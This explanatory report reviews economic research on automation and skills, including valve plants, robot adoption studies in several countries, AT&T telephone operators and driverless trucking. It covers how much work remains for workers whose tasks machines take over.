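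Some plants gained extra work making customised valves. Quicker set-up made short production runs cheaper, and plants that bought new machine tools or 3D design software were more likely to reduce their share of standard catalogue orders. Meanwhile, production of standard valves was moving to low-wage countries.

In the survey, plants also reported whether six skills had become more or less important for machine operators: mathematics, computer use, programming, problem-solving, knowledge of cutting tools and running several machines. For each skill, at least half the plants said it had become more important. Plants that had adopted new equipment were more likely than others to report a greater need for computer skills, programming and knowledge of cutting tools. The link between new equipment and a greater need for problem-solving was weaker.

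Knowledge of cutting tools is an old craft skill, so its link with new equipment is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation simply deskills workers. But respondents at about 12% of plants said this knowledge had become less important, and those at 16% said the same of mathematics.

Plants required little additional schooling for these skills. Operators needed a high school diploma at 71% of plants, but a technical school certificate at only 4% and an apprenticeship at 5%. Many plants trained their own staff instead. Between 1997 and 2002, 21% introduced training in technical skills, and these plants cut their set-up times by more than new machines alone would explain.

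Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues found that operators in British valve plants also needed more technical and problem-solving skills after new equipment arrived (*International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies*, 2009).

An operator who programs a machine, sets it up and works out why a part came out wrong does much of a technician's job. The valve plants are therefore good evidence that some production jobs became technical, but weaker evidence about what happened to the workers in those jobs, because the survey did not follow individuals and a plant could have met its new needs by hiring. The survey also missed plants that had closed by 2002. Some of the rise in skill across the industry may have come from simple work moving abroad, although that would not easily explain why plants with new machines reported larger increases than plants without them.

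### What American firms report

The US Census Bureau later asked firms in every industry similar questions. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey of more than 300,000 firms about their use of artificial intelligence, robots, other automatic equipment, specialised software and cloud computing from 2016 to 2018. Only 2% of firms used robots, but these were mostly large firms and employed 15.7% of American workers. In manufacturing, 52% of workers were at firms that used at least one of the five technologies to automate tasks.

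Between 30% and 40% of users, depending on the technology, said it had increased their need for skills. Almost none reported a decrease. According to the Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation*, between 67% and 78% reported no change in how many people they employed. Among robot users, nearly equal shares reported job losses and gains.

These answers do not show that jobs became more skilled, and they may understate job losses. The survey asked whether the skill level of the firm's workers had risen "overall". A firm that only dismisses operators, like the invented factory that bought robots and hired no technicians, can truthfully report a more skilled workforce even though nobody's job has become more skilled. Firms also reported only the direction of each change, so a loss of two jobs counted the same as a loss of two hundred. The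 Census Bureau warns that some firms may have been reluctant to admit to job cuts.

Firms could not report on their competitors either. If a firm with robots wins customers from a firm without them, the first may expand while the second lays people off, and neither would attribute the layoffs to adopting robots.

*Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) found signs of this in American factories between 2010 and 2022 by comparing plants that adopted robots with plants in the same industry and labour market that did not. Job advertisements at the adopters rose by about 150% relative to the other plants, and employment rose by 15%. Plants without robots lost workers. An earlier version of the research, *The Effects of Robots on the Workplace* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2024), calculated that gains and losses roughly cancelled out within each industry.

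Advertisements measure hiring efforts, which may explain the gap between 150% and 15%. A plant can advertise the same job several times, or advertise to replace people who leave.

According to the advertisements, people who worked directly with the robots needed more design, programming, maintenance and repair skills, but most other jobs in the plant required the same mix of skills as before. Urtasun's summary for the robot industry body IFR, *Robots and Work*, gives the example of a General Electric plant in Norwich, New York. Of the 169 jobs the plant advertised between 2014 and 2022, five were for robotic welders, the first in 2017. It also advertised 33 other welding jobs from 2017 on. The plant asked for troubleshooting skills in a fifth of its advertisements for ordinary welders before the robots arrived, and in more than half afterwards.

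Demand for support staff rose by a smaller percentage than demand for production workers, so the robots did not shift these plants towards support jobs, contrary to what the composition claim would suggest. Where work became more technical, much of the change happened within production jobs such as welding.

### Evidence from Portugal and Finland

*Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups* (Tiedtke, 2025) found that a very different group gained from automation. The study used records from 2004 to 2021 covering nearly all private firms outside finance in mainland Portugal, including each worker's education, occupation and hours. Portugal makes very little automation equipment, so customs data on imports show fairly well when a firm bought some. Firms tend to buy it in occasional large orders. Tiedtke compared working hours before and after such an order with hours at firms that placed theirs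 later.

Tiedtke found that hours rose for blue-collar workers, workers with little education and workers doing routine manual tasks, but found no significant gain for highly educated workers or for professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The result was the same for industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools and other kinds of automation.

After automating, small firms added hours in most skill groups, while large firms cut them, most sharply for STEM professionals. Because small firms are far more numerous, a simple average across firms shows a gain. When Tiedtke weighted firms by their initial hours worked, the average became a 17% decline.

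This contradicts the idea that automation always favours the more educated, but it does not show that the work became simpler. Portuguese records list workers' education and occupation but not their tasks. An American valve operator who learned to program at work would appear in such data as a blue-collar worker without a degree. More hours for people like that could mean either that machines had made the work easier or that less educated workers were doing harder work. STEM professionals are mostly engineers, scientists and software specialists, so their losses are weak evidence about technicians.

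Research elsewhere in Europe is also inconsistent. In Tiedtke's review, one study of French firms found that production workers lost jobs after automation, while others found that they gained jobs. In the Netherlands, one study found losses among workers with little education, and another found them among workers with a mid-level education.

In Finland, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022) found a third result in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*. Among manufacturers that applied for government subsidies to buy new technology, they compared firms that received the money with similar firms that did not. This reduces the risk of mistaking the effects of a growing business for the effects of its machines. Employment rose at the firms that invested, and the mix of skills among their workers stayed the same.

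Hirvonen and colleagues explain this by the fact that the Finnish manufacturers mostly used the equipment to make something new, rather than to make the same product with less labour. In a Finnish-language summary from the research institute Etla, they add that many of the country's manufacturers specialise in flexible, high-value production, where firms buy technology mainly for quality, reliable delivery and new products.

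The American valve makers similarly moved into customised products. But such firms may not be typical. A subsidy programme attracts firms that want to invest and expand, and a large plant that makes a standard product has fewer uses for a new machine beyond cutting costs.

### Which tasks the machine takes

In the lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), David Autor and the technology researcher Neil Thompson offer an explanation for why automation raises the skill and pay of some jobs and lowers those of others. They compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but in the United States the typical crossing guard earned $36,370 a year and the typical controller $137,380. Far fewer people can do a controller's job, because it takes long training.

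Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, built this into a formal model. It has three main parts:

- Expertise is a ladder. If a worker's expertise is *e* and a task requires *t*, the worker can do the task only when *e* is at least *t*. An expert can do simple tasks, but a novice cannot do expert ones.
- Jobs are bundles. A worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine has not taken over, so the hardest remaining task decides who can enter.
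- Automation removes the need for a skill as well as the need for labour. Once a machine does the hardest task, people who could never do it can take the job.

When a machine takes over easy tasks, experts have more time for the work only they can do, and their pay tends to rise. If it takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, and competition from them lowers the pay of those already in the job.

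In an invented example, a machine-shop job has four tasks that take equal time: loading parts (difficulty 1), checking dimensions (3), adjusting the machine (5) and writing programs (7). Locally, 60 people can do work of difficulty 5, 40 of them can also do difficulty 7, and 30 can do difficulty 9. Everyone who qualifies takes a job, and the number of workers employers want is 100 minus twice the hourly wage in dollars. Because the hardest task has difficulty 7, 40 people qualify, and the wage settles at $30 an hour (100 − 2 × 30 = 40).

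| | Average difficulty | Hardest task | Qualified workers, all employed | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4 | 7 | 40 | $30 |
| A robot loads the parts | 5 | 7 | 40 | $30 |
| A robot loads the parts, and operators must diagnose its faults | 6 | 9 | 30 | $35 |
| Software writes the programs | 3 | 5 | 60 | $20 |

Software that writes the programs lets 20 more people qualify for the job, but the original 40 lose a third of their hourly pay. The loading robot, by contrast, raises the average difficulty of the work from 4 to 5. It does not by itself shut anyone out, because the hardest task is the same as before. Fewer people qualify only if the robot adds a harder task, or if the employer decides that people who now spend all day on difficult work must be better at it. In the table, adding fault diagnosis raises the wage to $35 and leaves ten of the original workers unqualified.

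The example leaves out productivity. In Autor and Thompson's model, a machine that does the easy tasks also makes each expert more productive, so the wage in the second row would rise above $30. They assume that people buy much more of what the workers produce when its price falls. If people buy only a little more, as happened with cloth once most people had full wardrobes, employers need fewer workers and wages may not rise at all.

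To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by the words in its description. Words that are rare in everyday English and belong to one field, such as plumbing or engineering, counted as signs of expertise. They then identified which tasks each occupation had lost and gained.

Two kinds of clerk illustrate the result. Computers took over simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that needed judgement. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices, and left them to count items and stock shelves. Over the same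 period, their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their average wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that, across the whole set of occupations, wages rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Employment tended to fall in occupations that came to need more expertise and to grow in those that came to need less. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

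The essay describes opposite effects in two kinds of factory job. On repetitive assembly lines, routine tasks were often the most expert part of the work, so automating them lowered the skill required and the pay, and opened the jobs to more people. In production jobs that involved more judgement, the routine tasks were usually the simple ones, so automating them raised the skill required and the pay but reduced employment. The workers whose jobs became more like a technician's were therefore mostly those whose work already required judgement.

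Some of these changes in employment may have other causes. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could have fallen simply because each clerk got more done and firms did not need more accounts. The growth of online shopping would have created work for inventory clerks even if their tasks had not changed. Measuring expertise by vocabulary is also imprecise, because common words can describe a difficult task.

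A more basic problem is that the model takes the bundle of tasks in a job as given and does not explain why those tasks go together, even though employers can change the bundle. In *Industrial Relations and Automation*, Killingsworth (1962) observed that automation sometimes eliminates a whole job but more often removes parts of several, and the employer can then combine the remaining tasks into new jobs. For instance, when numerical control arrived, employers could assign the programming to the machinist or to an office. The controller took over the same task either way, but the machinist's job came to require more expertise if it included programming and less if the office did the programming.

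## What happened to the workers whose tasks were automated

A factory can make a job more technical and then hire someone new to do it. European researchers have tested whether the workers themselves become technicians, using tax and social security records that follow individuals from job to job. Two economists have traced US telephone operators of the 1920s and 1930s, whose central task was almost completely automated.

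### German factory workers who kept their employer

The best evidence that automation turns the workers themselves into technicians comes from Germany, which has long used more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses social security records with the job histories of almost all private-sector employees.

They first compared 402 local areas between 1994 and 2014. They used each area's mix of industries to measure its exposure to robots, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had in their American study. More exposed areas lost about 1.7 factory jobs per robot relative to other areas. But service firms there added roughly as many jobs, so total employment did not fall as it had in the United States.

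Most of the lost factory jobs were ones that newcomers would otherwise have taken. For every 100 factory jobs that a more exposed area lost:

- 37 more people were still at the plant where they had worked in 1994.
- 54 fewer people had moved from one factory to another.
- 53 fewer young people had gone into manufacturing after 1994.
- 30 fewer people had come into manufacturing from other sectors, other areas or unemployment.

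Existing factory workers therefore account for only 17 of the 100 lost jobs (54 minus 37). This fits the argument that employers can automate gradually and reduce their workforce through ordinary turnover. The young people who did not get factory jobs mostly went into services. In exposed areas, more of them earned degrees and fewer completed apprenticeships.

About three-quarters of the extra people who stayed at their plants had changed occupation by 2014. Dauth and colleagues judged the new occupations by typical pay, share of graduates and how much of the work was abstract rather than routine. By each measure, workers who stayed moved up further in areas with more robots.

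The average improvement was small, however. The share of routine tasks in these workers' occupations fell by 0.4 percentage points more in an area with fairly high exposure (the 75th percentile) than in one with fairly low exposure (the 25th). None of the improvements in job quality is clearly different from zero under the more cautious of the study's two sets of standard errors. A better occupation is also not necessarily a technical one. A welder who became a production scheduler could count as having moved up as much as one who learned to repair robots.

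Dauth and colleagues then followed 720,562 manufacturing workers who, in 1994, were aged 22 to 44 and had held their jobs for at least two years. The table scales their estimates to compare two otherwise similar workers over the next 20 years, one in an industry that added 26 robots per thousand workers (the 75th percentile) and one in an industry that added 5.5 (the 25th).

| Where the worker in the high-robot industry worked | Difference in days employed | Difference in earnings, as a share of one year's initial pay |
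|---|---|---|
| Original plant, same occupation | +71 | +13% |
| Original plant, different occupation | +101 | +31% |
| Other manufacturing plants | −91 | −37% |
| Outside manufacturing | −50 | −15% |
| All jobs | +30 | −9% |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding, and neither total is statistically different from zero.

Over two decades, the worker in the high-robot industry spent about 171 more days at the original plant, 101 of them in a new occupation, which is a modest change. Between workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure, the difference was 894 days, about 526 of them in a new occupation.

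Workers stayed at their original plant an extra 171 days, or 47% of a year, and their earnings there rose by about 43% of a year's pay. The gain therefore came mainly from staying longer, with little sign of higher pay, although Dauth and colleagues also credit higher wages for it.

The paper reports significant losses among workers who had to leave. In the table, time with other employers falls by 141 days, or 39% of a year, but earnings there fall by 52% of a year's pay. The lost days alone do not explain a drop that large, so the people who moved probably also earned less per day.

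Machine operators in the high-robot industry lost about 41% of one year's pay over the 20 years, compared with operators in the low-robot industry. Workers in a category that combined processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Engineers, scientists and managers may have gained slightly, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Operators had the largest losses, which suggests that robots did not turn most of them into well-paid technicians.

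These results are probably better than they would be for the whole workforce, because nobody in the sample was over 44 at the start, and older workers fared worst in several other studies.

### Pay at Dutch firms that bought robots

In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed 333,000 people who worked in Dutch industry between 2009 and 2020. They used trade records to identify firms that imported robots. Only 218 did, but these were mostly large and employed nearly 7% of the workers in the firms studied.

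Acemoglu and colleagues called workers "directly affected" if robots could do much of their work, as in routine manual jobs. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay was about 5.4% lower for these workers and 3.4% higher for their coworkers.

But part of that difference existed before the robots arrived. Firms that later bought robots already employed unusually well-paid people in the jobs that robots could not do. An invented example shows why this matters:

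| Hourly pay | Assembler | Engineer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that never buys robots | €20.00 | €30.00 | €10.00 |
| Firm that buys robots, before | €20.00 | €34.00 | €14.00 |
| Firm that buys robots, after | €19.80 | €34.50 | €14.70 |

The pay gap between the same assembler and engineer widened by €0.70 after the purchase. Comparing the two firms after the purchase would put the robots' effect at €4.70, because that figure includes €4.00 that reflects whom the firm employed in the first place.

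Acemoglu and colleagues corrected for this by giving each worker a separate baseline, called a worker fixed effect, so that the estimates depend on changes in each person's pay rather than permanent differences between people. The estimated loss for directly affected workers then shrank to about 1%, and the gain for their colleagues shrank to 1.5%.

The corrected estimate is that routine manual workers' pay fell by 0.8%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way, so it may not have fallen at all. Their pay did clearly fall relative to that of their colleagues in the same firm, by 2.3%.

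The corrected figures understate the harm to anyone who lost a job, because people without jobs have no hourly wage to measure. Directly affected workers also appear to have lost employment and hours, though most of these estimates are too imprecise to be certain. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, which may be why few of these workers became unemployed.

The Dutch results also indirectly test the technician pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues identified workers' occupations from surveys that could be up to ten years old, so an assembler who became a technician would usually still count as directly affected. If many assemblers had moved into better-paid technical work, average pay among directly affected workers should have risen, but it did not. Some promotions may have come too late to appear, since the records cover 12 years and many firms bought their robots partway through.

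Robots also affected workers at firms that did not buy any. When robot users' share of an industry's sales was one standard deviation higher, directly affected workers at the other firms lost about 4.6% of their income relative to their colleagues. These workers had even less chance of becoming robot technicians, because their employers had no robots to maintain.

### Whom automating firms hired and lost

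Danish firms that imported robots changed their workforces much as the composition claim predicts. Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, linked records of workers and firms to 454 cases in which a firm imported robots. These firms increased output by 20% but spent 20% less on production workers' wages. They also hired more "tech workers", a category that includes skilled technicians, engineers and researchers. Their total wage bill rose by 8%.

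Humlum then built a model of the Danish economy in which workers could change occupation. In the model, robots lowered the real wages of production workers in manufacturing by 6% and raised those of tech workers by 2.3%. The losses fell mainly on older production workers. Younger workers had fewer skills tied to their current jobs and more working years left to benefit from a new occupation.

The model also suggests that robots caused little of the growth in technical jobs. They explained only 8% of the rise in tech workers' share of Danish employment since 1990, compared with a quarter of the fall in production workers' share.

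James Bessen, the economist who studied cotton, steel and cars, also studied Dutch firms that invested in automation of any kind, with several co-authors. Dauth and colleagues report that Bessen and his co-authors found older workers in particular were more likely to leave these firms.

In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) compared 116 German factories that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with factories that had none. Employment rose by about 5% at the factories with new robots, and hiring rose by 24% in the year the robots arrived. The number of technicians and engineers grew, as did the number of managers. They attribute this growth to more hiring, because the rate at which people left these jobs did not change. This suggests that the factories did not rely mainly on turning their own workers into technicians, which would have required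 little outside hiring.

The number of people in simple manual jobs stayed the same, but more workers left these jobs and others replaced them. Across the factories as a whole, many more middle-aged and older workers left, while the number of workers aged 20 to 35 grew by 11% in the year the robots arrived and by 13% a year later.

Deng and colleagues tracked how many people held each kind of job, not individual careers, so some of the new technicians may have come from the shop floor. They also looked only as far as the year after the robots arrived, while the German workers who changed occupation inside their plants had 20 years to do so. A surge in orders could also have led a factory to both buy robots and hire more people.

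Dauth and colleagues found that fewer young people entered manufacturing in German areas with more robots, while Deng and colleagues found that German factories with new robots hired more young people. Both findings could be true if competing factories without robots cut their hiring of young people. That would match the American evidence that plants with robots grew while others in the same industry shrank.

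### Telephone operators in the United States

Telephone operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Over the next two decades AT&T brought in dial telephones and mechanical switches, which let callers connect local calls themselves. By 1940, 60% of the telephones in its network used dials.

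Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched to dial telephones at different times, often for reasons unrelated to local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not until 1939. In a city of up to 100,000 people, the whole system usually changed at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators then fell by 50% to 80%.

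To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 of them across two censuses ten years apart. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had already linked to census records, because many women changed their surnames when they married and were hard to trace by name. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

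Ten years later, people who had been operators in the cities that switched were less likely to still be operators, and less likely to be working at all, than those in cities that had not. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry. Others, especially older women, had left the workforce, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

These women did worse even though telephone companies were well placed to reduce staff gradually. The companies usually spent two or three years preparing for the change, and as many as 40% of operators left each year anyway. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would have lost 64% of its operators within two years if all were equally likely to leave. But high turnover mostly reflects people who come and go quickly, so it does little to protect the minority who intend to stay, and operating a switchboard was one of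 the few jobs then open to women that could become a career.

Mechanical switching created technical jobs maintaining the equipment, but the new technicians tended to be men, and nearly all the operators were women. Exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work was more complex than connecting local calls, and companies wanted experienced staff for it. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of the industry's operators who were 25 or younger fell from 69% to 28%.

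For a decade, much of this job loss did not show up in national figures. The telephone industry went from about 135,000 operators in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the network was growing so fast, even as women in one city after another lost their jobs. By 1940 the number had fallen to 153,000.

Young women who entered the labour market after their city switched fared much better than the operators. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations had been. Many became typists or secretaries, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard. Others went into restaurant work, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

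Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that these jobs appeared because other employers found uses for young women who were now looking for work. The new switches had little to do with the jobs and, they found, only a small effect on productivity. But in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and during the Great Depression, the loss of operator jobs tended to outweigh the growth of other work.

### How much workers recover by changing occupation

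Workers who lose pay to automation can try to move to an occupation that is doing better. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) estimates that they recover only about 20% of their wage losses this way. If automation lowered pay in an occupation by $10,000 a year, its workers would get back about $2,000 on average by moving.

Fan argues that automation tends to affect similar occupations at the same time. An assembler could most easily become a machine operator or a packer, but machines are taking over tasks in those jobs too. Occupations that machines have barely affected usually need different skills, so few assemblers can move into them without a large drop in pay. Fan also found that manual skills transfer less easily between occupations than cognitive skills.

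The 20% figure comes from a model and covers artificial intelligence as well as older forms of automation. Fan identified the exposed occupations by asking the language model GPT-4o which of 19,200 work tasks machines could perform. In a version of the model that allows for change over time, workers recover about half of their losses when automation spreads gradually, but only about a third if AI becomes as widespread as older automation by 2030.

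In Humlum's Danish model, production workers' wages would have fallen five times as far if nobody could change occupation. This result seems more optimistic than Fan's, but it mostly concerns the workers who stay. When some production workers leave and fewer young people take up the work, employers have fewer workers to choose from, so wages fall less. Fan's model includes this effect too, and its 20% is the share of the remaining wage losses that workers recover.

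### When employers moved workers into new jobs

Workers moved up mainly when their employer kept them and had other work to give them. In Germany, the effect of robots on staying at the original plant was twice as large in areas with above-median union membership. These areas also lost about a third as many factory jobs for a given increase in robots.

Unions may not be the whole reason, because areas with strong unions could differ in other ways. Dauth and colleagues treat union membership as a sign of wider protection for existing staff. German works councils, for example, represent a company's employees and can negotiate changes to pay agreements to prevent mass layoffs. If a firm cannot easily dismiss a welder, it has more reason to find them another job. However, workers in strongly unionised areas were no more likely than others to find a job at another factory.

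Dutch firms also found it hard to dismiss staff, but directly affected workers still fell behind their colleagues in pay, which suggests that protection from dismissal is not enough by itself. A firm must also have better work available. Dauth and colleagues think robots made German plants more productive, which increased the need for tasks that robots could not do. The Danish firms that expanded their output by 20% would likewise have had new positions to fill.

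Even employers with new technical work on site did not always offer it to the people whose tasks they had automated. AT&T's exchanges needed technicians, but few operators became technicians. The German factories that installed their first robots hired heavily, although they already employed people who knew the products and the older machines.

The evidence on training is weaker, because none of these studies tested a training programme. About 75% of the German workers whom Dauth and colleagues followed had completed vocational training, usually an apprenticeship. Robots reduced these workers' earnings about as much as the earnings of workers without such a qualification, although the training may have made it easier to learn another skilled job. Existing workers also did not move up by going to university.

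Employer training may matter more than earlier qualifications. Some of the American valve makers taught their machine operators technical skills when new equipment arrived, and the work became more technical. But an employer is more likely to pay for such training if the worker will stay long enough to use it, which puts older workers at a disadvantage.

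## What remains of a truck driver's work when highway driving is automated

Trucking companies may have other work for drivers who lose their highway trips to automation, because the job includes tasks besides driving and because developers expect highways to be easier to automate than city streets. How much work remains depends on how much of their time drivers spend on the highway.

### A driver's tasks

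Alden Woodrow, who led Uber's self-driving truck product, rode with a load of tomatoes from Stockton to a cannery and noted what the drivers did. They moved axles, checked brakes and air hoses, and talked to people at the site, according to Route Fifty's *Could Self-Driving Trucks Be Good for Truckers?* (2018), an article from *The Atlantic*.

The table shows where each task goes if a driverless truck covers the highway and human drivers cover the local roads at both ends.

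| Task | On the highway | At either end |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Automated | Stays with a driver |
| Inspecting the truck and trailer | Sensors find some faults; yard staff check the rest | Stays with a driver |
| Securing cargo | Sensors can detect a shifted load, but a person must come out to fix it | Stays with a driver or the customer's staff |
| Coupling trailers | None | Yard staff or a driver |
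| Loading and unloading | None | Stays with a driver, where drivers do it now |
| Paperwork | The log of driving hours disappears | Delivery documents stay with a driver |
| Dealing with customers | None | Stays with a driver |
| Breakdowns | Passes to repair crews | Driver calls a repair crew, or makes a minor fix |

The local driver's job in the right-hand column is hardly more technical than before. Machine operators in the American valve plants gained programming work when new equipment arrived, but in trucking other people do the new technical work, such as checking sensors. In Autor and Thompson's terms, automation removes the easier driving and leaves the harder, which tends to support pay but reduce the number of jobs.

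### Whether the other tasks protect the job

In the late 2010s, Goldman Sachs expected trucking to lose 25,000 jobs a month as self-driving trucks spread, and the McKinsey Global Institute said it could lose 1.5 million over ten years.

In *Truck-Driving Jobs*, the economists Gittleman and Monaco (2020) argued for three reasons that predictions of job losses from automation were too high. Journalists often misread the official job categories and so counted too many truck drivers. Drivers also do work besides driving, and employers will still need people to do it. Finally, long-haul trips are much easier to automate than local ones, but most drivers work locally.

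*Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, a short research summary, bases its estimate of the jobs at risk mainly on how far trucks travel. It assumes Level 4 trucks, which drive themselves only in certain conditions. About a quarter of heavy trucks worked on hauls of 201 miles or more, so it counts about a quarter of heavy-truck drivers, or 450,000 people, as at risk. This figure is an upper limit because it treats every driver on those hauls as replaceable.

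The points about headcount and distance are persuasive, but the point about other tasks is weaker because local drivers do most of those tasks, and their jobs are least at risk from the first driverless trucks.

Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav (2022) interviewed five truck drivers, along with people from self-driving truck companies, a logistics firm and a union. They found that drivers who work for a trucking company do no significant repairs. When something breaks, the driver calls the company, which sends a repair crew or books the truck into a garage. Some drivers replaced broken headlights, but others said their employers preferred them to leave repairs to experts. Some union contracts exclude maintenance and unloading from a driver's duties.

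Mohan and Vaishnav concluded that long-haul driving had in effect become a single task. None of the drivers saw a major obstacle to automating the highway part of a trip, although several mentioned bad weather, missing lane markings and lost GPS signals.

A sample of five drivers is too small to represent the industry, and the researchers found them by starting with people who had podcasts or YouTube channels about trucking. Joe Rajkovacz of the Western States Trucking Association, who drove a truck for nearly 30 years, disagreed that drivers add little on the highway. He told *The Atlantic* that a driver can make basic repairs a hundred miles from anywhere and keep going, while a truck with nobody on board would need a tow. Drivers who own their trucks also have more reason to repair them than employees do.

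Occasional repairs don't justify a driver in every truck. Suppose one trip in 200 needs a roadside repair. The company can pay a crew to go to that truck and save a driver's wages on the other 199 trips. A driver's other tasks would protect a long-haul job only if they came up on most trips and in places where no other worker was available.

### The transfer hub

Most plans for driverless trucking leave the local roads to people. A transfer hub is a yard near a highway where a trailer passes between a human-driven truck and a driverless one. Truckinginfo's *Uber Outlines Autonomous Truck Hub-to-Hub Freight Model* describes the trip in three stages:

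1. A local driver collects a loaded trailer from the sender and leaves it at a hub.
2. A driverless tractor takes the trailer along the highway to a hub near its destination.
3. Another local driver takes it to the customer.

The arrangement depends on "drop-and-hook", in which drivers leave one trailer and pick up another that somebody else has already loaded. Otherwise local drivers would have to wait at the warehouse while staff loaded the trailer.

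Transfer hubs appeal to trucking companies because they could lower costs. *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2021) cites an estimate by the consultancy Roland Berger that hubs could cut operating costs by 22% to 40%. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) mentions savings of 27% to 40% from a case study in the Southeast, in which a computer model scheduled trucks to reduce the miles they travelled empty.

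Uber's developers expected city streets, loading docks and busy yards to stay difficult to automate for a long time, but some local trips are already driverless. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a presentation sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, notes that the company Gatik began driverless runs for Walmart in 2021 on a 7.4-mile route in Bentonville, Arkansas. A short, repeated route is much easier to automate than trips to a different warehouse every day, so local drivers on fixed routes have less protection from automation than the hub plan suggests.

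### How many long-haul hours are on the highway

Mohan and Vaishnav estimated how much long-haul work would remain for people if driverless trucks ran between hubs. They measured this work in operator-hours, the driver hours needed to move a set of shipments.

1. They took the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a government sample of 5.9 million shipments from about 60,000 business sites. They kept the nearly 1.5 million that travelled more than 150 miles by truck.
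2. For most of these, they used Google Maps to find a likely route. They counted stretches with an average speed of at least 50 miles an hour as highway and slower stretches as local roads, with half the local driving at each end.
3. They calculated the driving time and applied the federal limit on drivers' hours, so that a driver rested for 10 hours after 11 hours at the wheel.
4. They scaled the sample up to the whole country and divided the highway hours by the total.

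Suppose the local driving on a trip takes *U* hours and the highway driving takes *H* hours. After the first local leg, the driver has 11 − *U*/2 hours left that day. If *H* is no larger than that, the highway leg needs no rest. Otherwise:

highway operator-hours = *H* + 10 × (number of rests)

number of rests = (*H* − hours left on the first day) ÷ 11, rounded up

Two invented trips show the effect of distance. Both assume 60 miles an hour on highways and 30 on local roads.

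| | 210-mile trip | 1,200-mile trip |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 3 hours | 19 hours |
| Rest on the road | 0 hours | 10 hours |
| Local driving, both ends | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total operator-hours | 4 hours | 31 hours |
| Highway share | 75% | 94% |

On the longer trip, the driver spends an hour reaching the highway and has 10 hours of driving time left. The highway leg takes 19 hours of driving, so the driver must stop once, which brings the leg to 29 hours.

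Highway driving made up 94% of operator-hours across all the long-haul shipments, and all of those hours are at risk if driverless trucks can use every American highway all year. If the trucks can run only within and between the southern states, where the weather is mild and companies did most of their testing, 10% of operator-hours are at risk. Allowing them into the rest of the country from April to September raises the share to over half. Adding year-round service on trips longer than 500 miles raises it by another 33 percentage points.

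The number of jobs at risk therefore depends heavily on where and in what weather the trucks can drive. Aurora's driverless service between Dallas and Houston, which began in May 2025, falls within the 10% case. Making the trucks able to handle northern winters would affect far more drivers than adding another route in Texas.

The measure includes rest on the road but leaves out other parts of a driver's day, and both choices make the highway share look larger. In the 1,200-mile example, the driver rests for 10 of the 29 highway hours. Counting this rest is reasonable when measuring how long a trip occupies a driver, but the hours local drivers rest at home aren't counted as part of a delivery. Counting only driving time lowers the highway share of that trip from 94% to 90%.

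Loading, waiting and paperwork happen at the start and end of a trip, so local drivers would still do most of them. If these tasks took four hours in total, the highway share would fall to 83% on the longer trip, even with rest included, and to 38% on the shorter one.

### How much freight would have to grow

Developers argue that local driving will grow enough to make up for the lost highway work. Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) predicts more local delivery work for human drivers, which would keep them closer to home. It also cites a Department of Transportation projection that the industry will need more drivers each year even as automated trucks spread. But companies have to replace drivers who leave, so they can keep hiring every year while the number of jobs falls.

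Local driving can replace the lost work only if freight grows, because each trip leaves fewer hours for people. Of every 100 long-haul operator-hours today, Mohan and Vaishnav's highest estimate leaves six to human drivers. If the amount of freight is multiplied by *g*, and new shipments resemble the old ones, then:

human hours = 6 × *g*

Freight would have to grow about 17-fold (100 ÷ 6) to restore all 100 hours. If it grew by 50%, human drivers would work nine hours instead of six, and the net loss would fall from 94 hours to 91.

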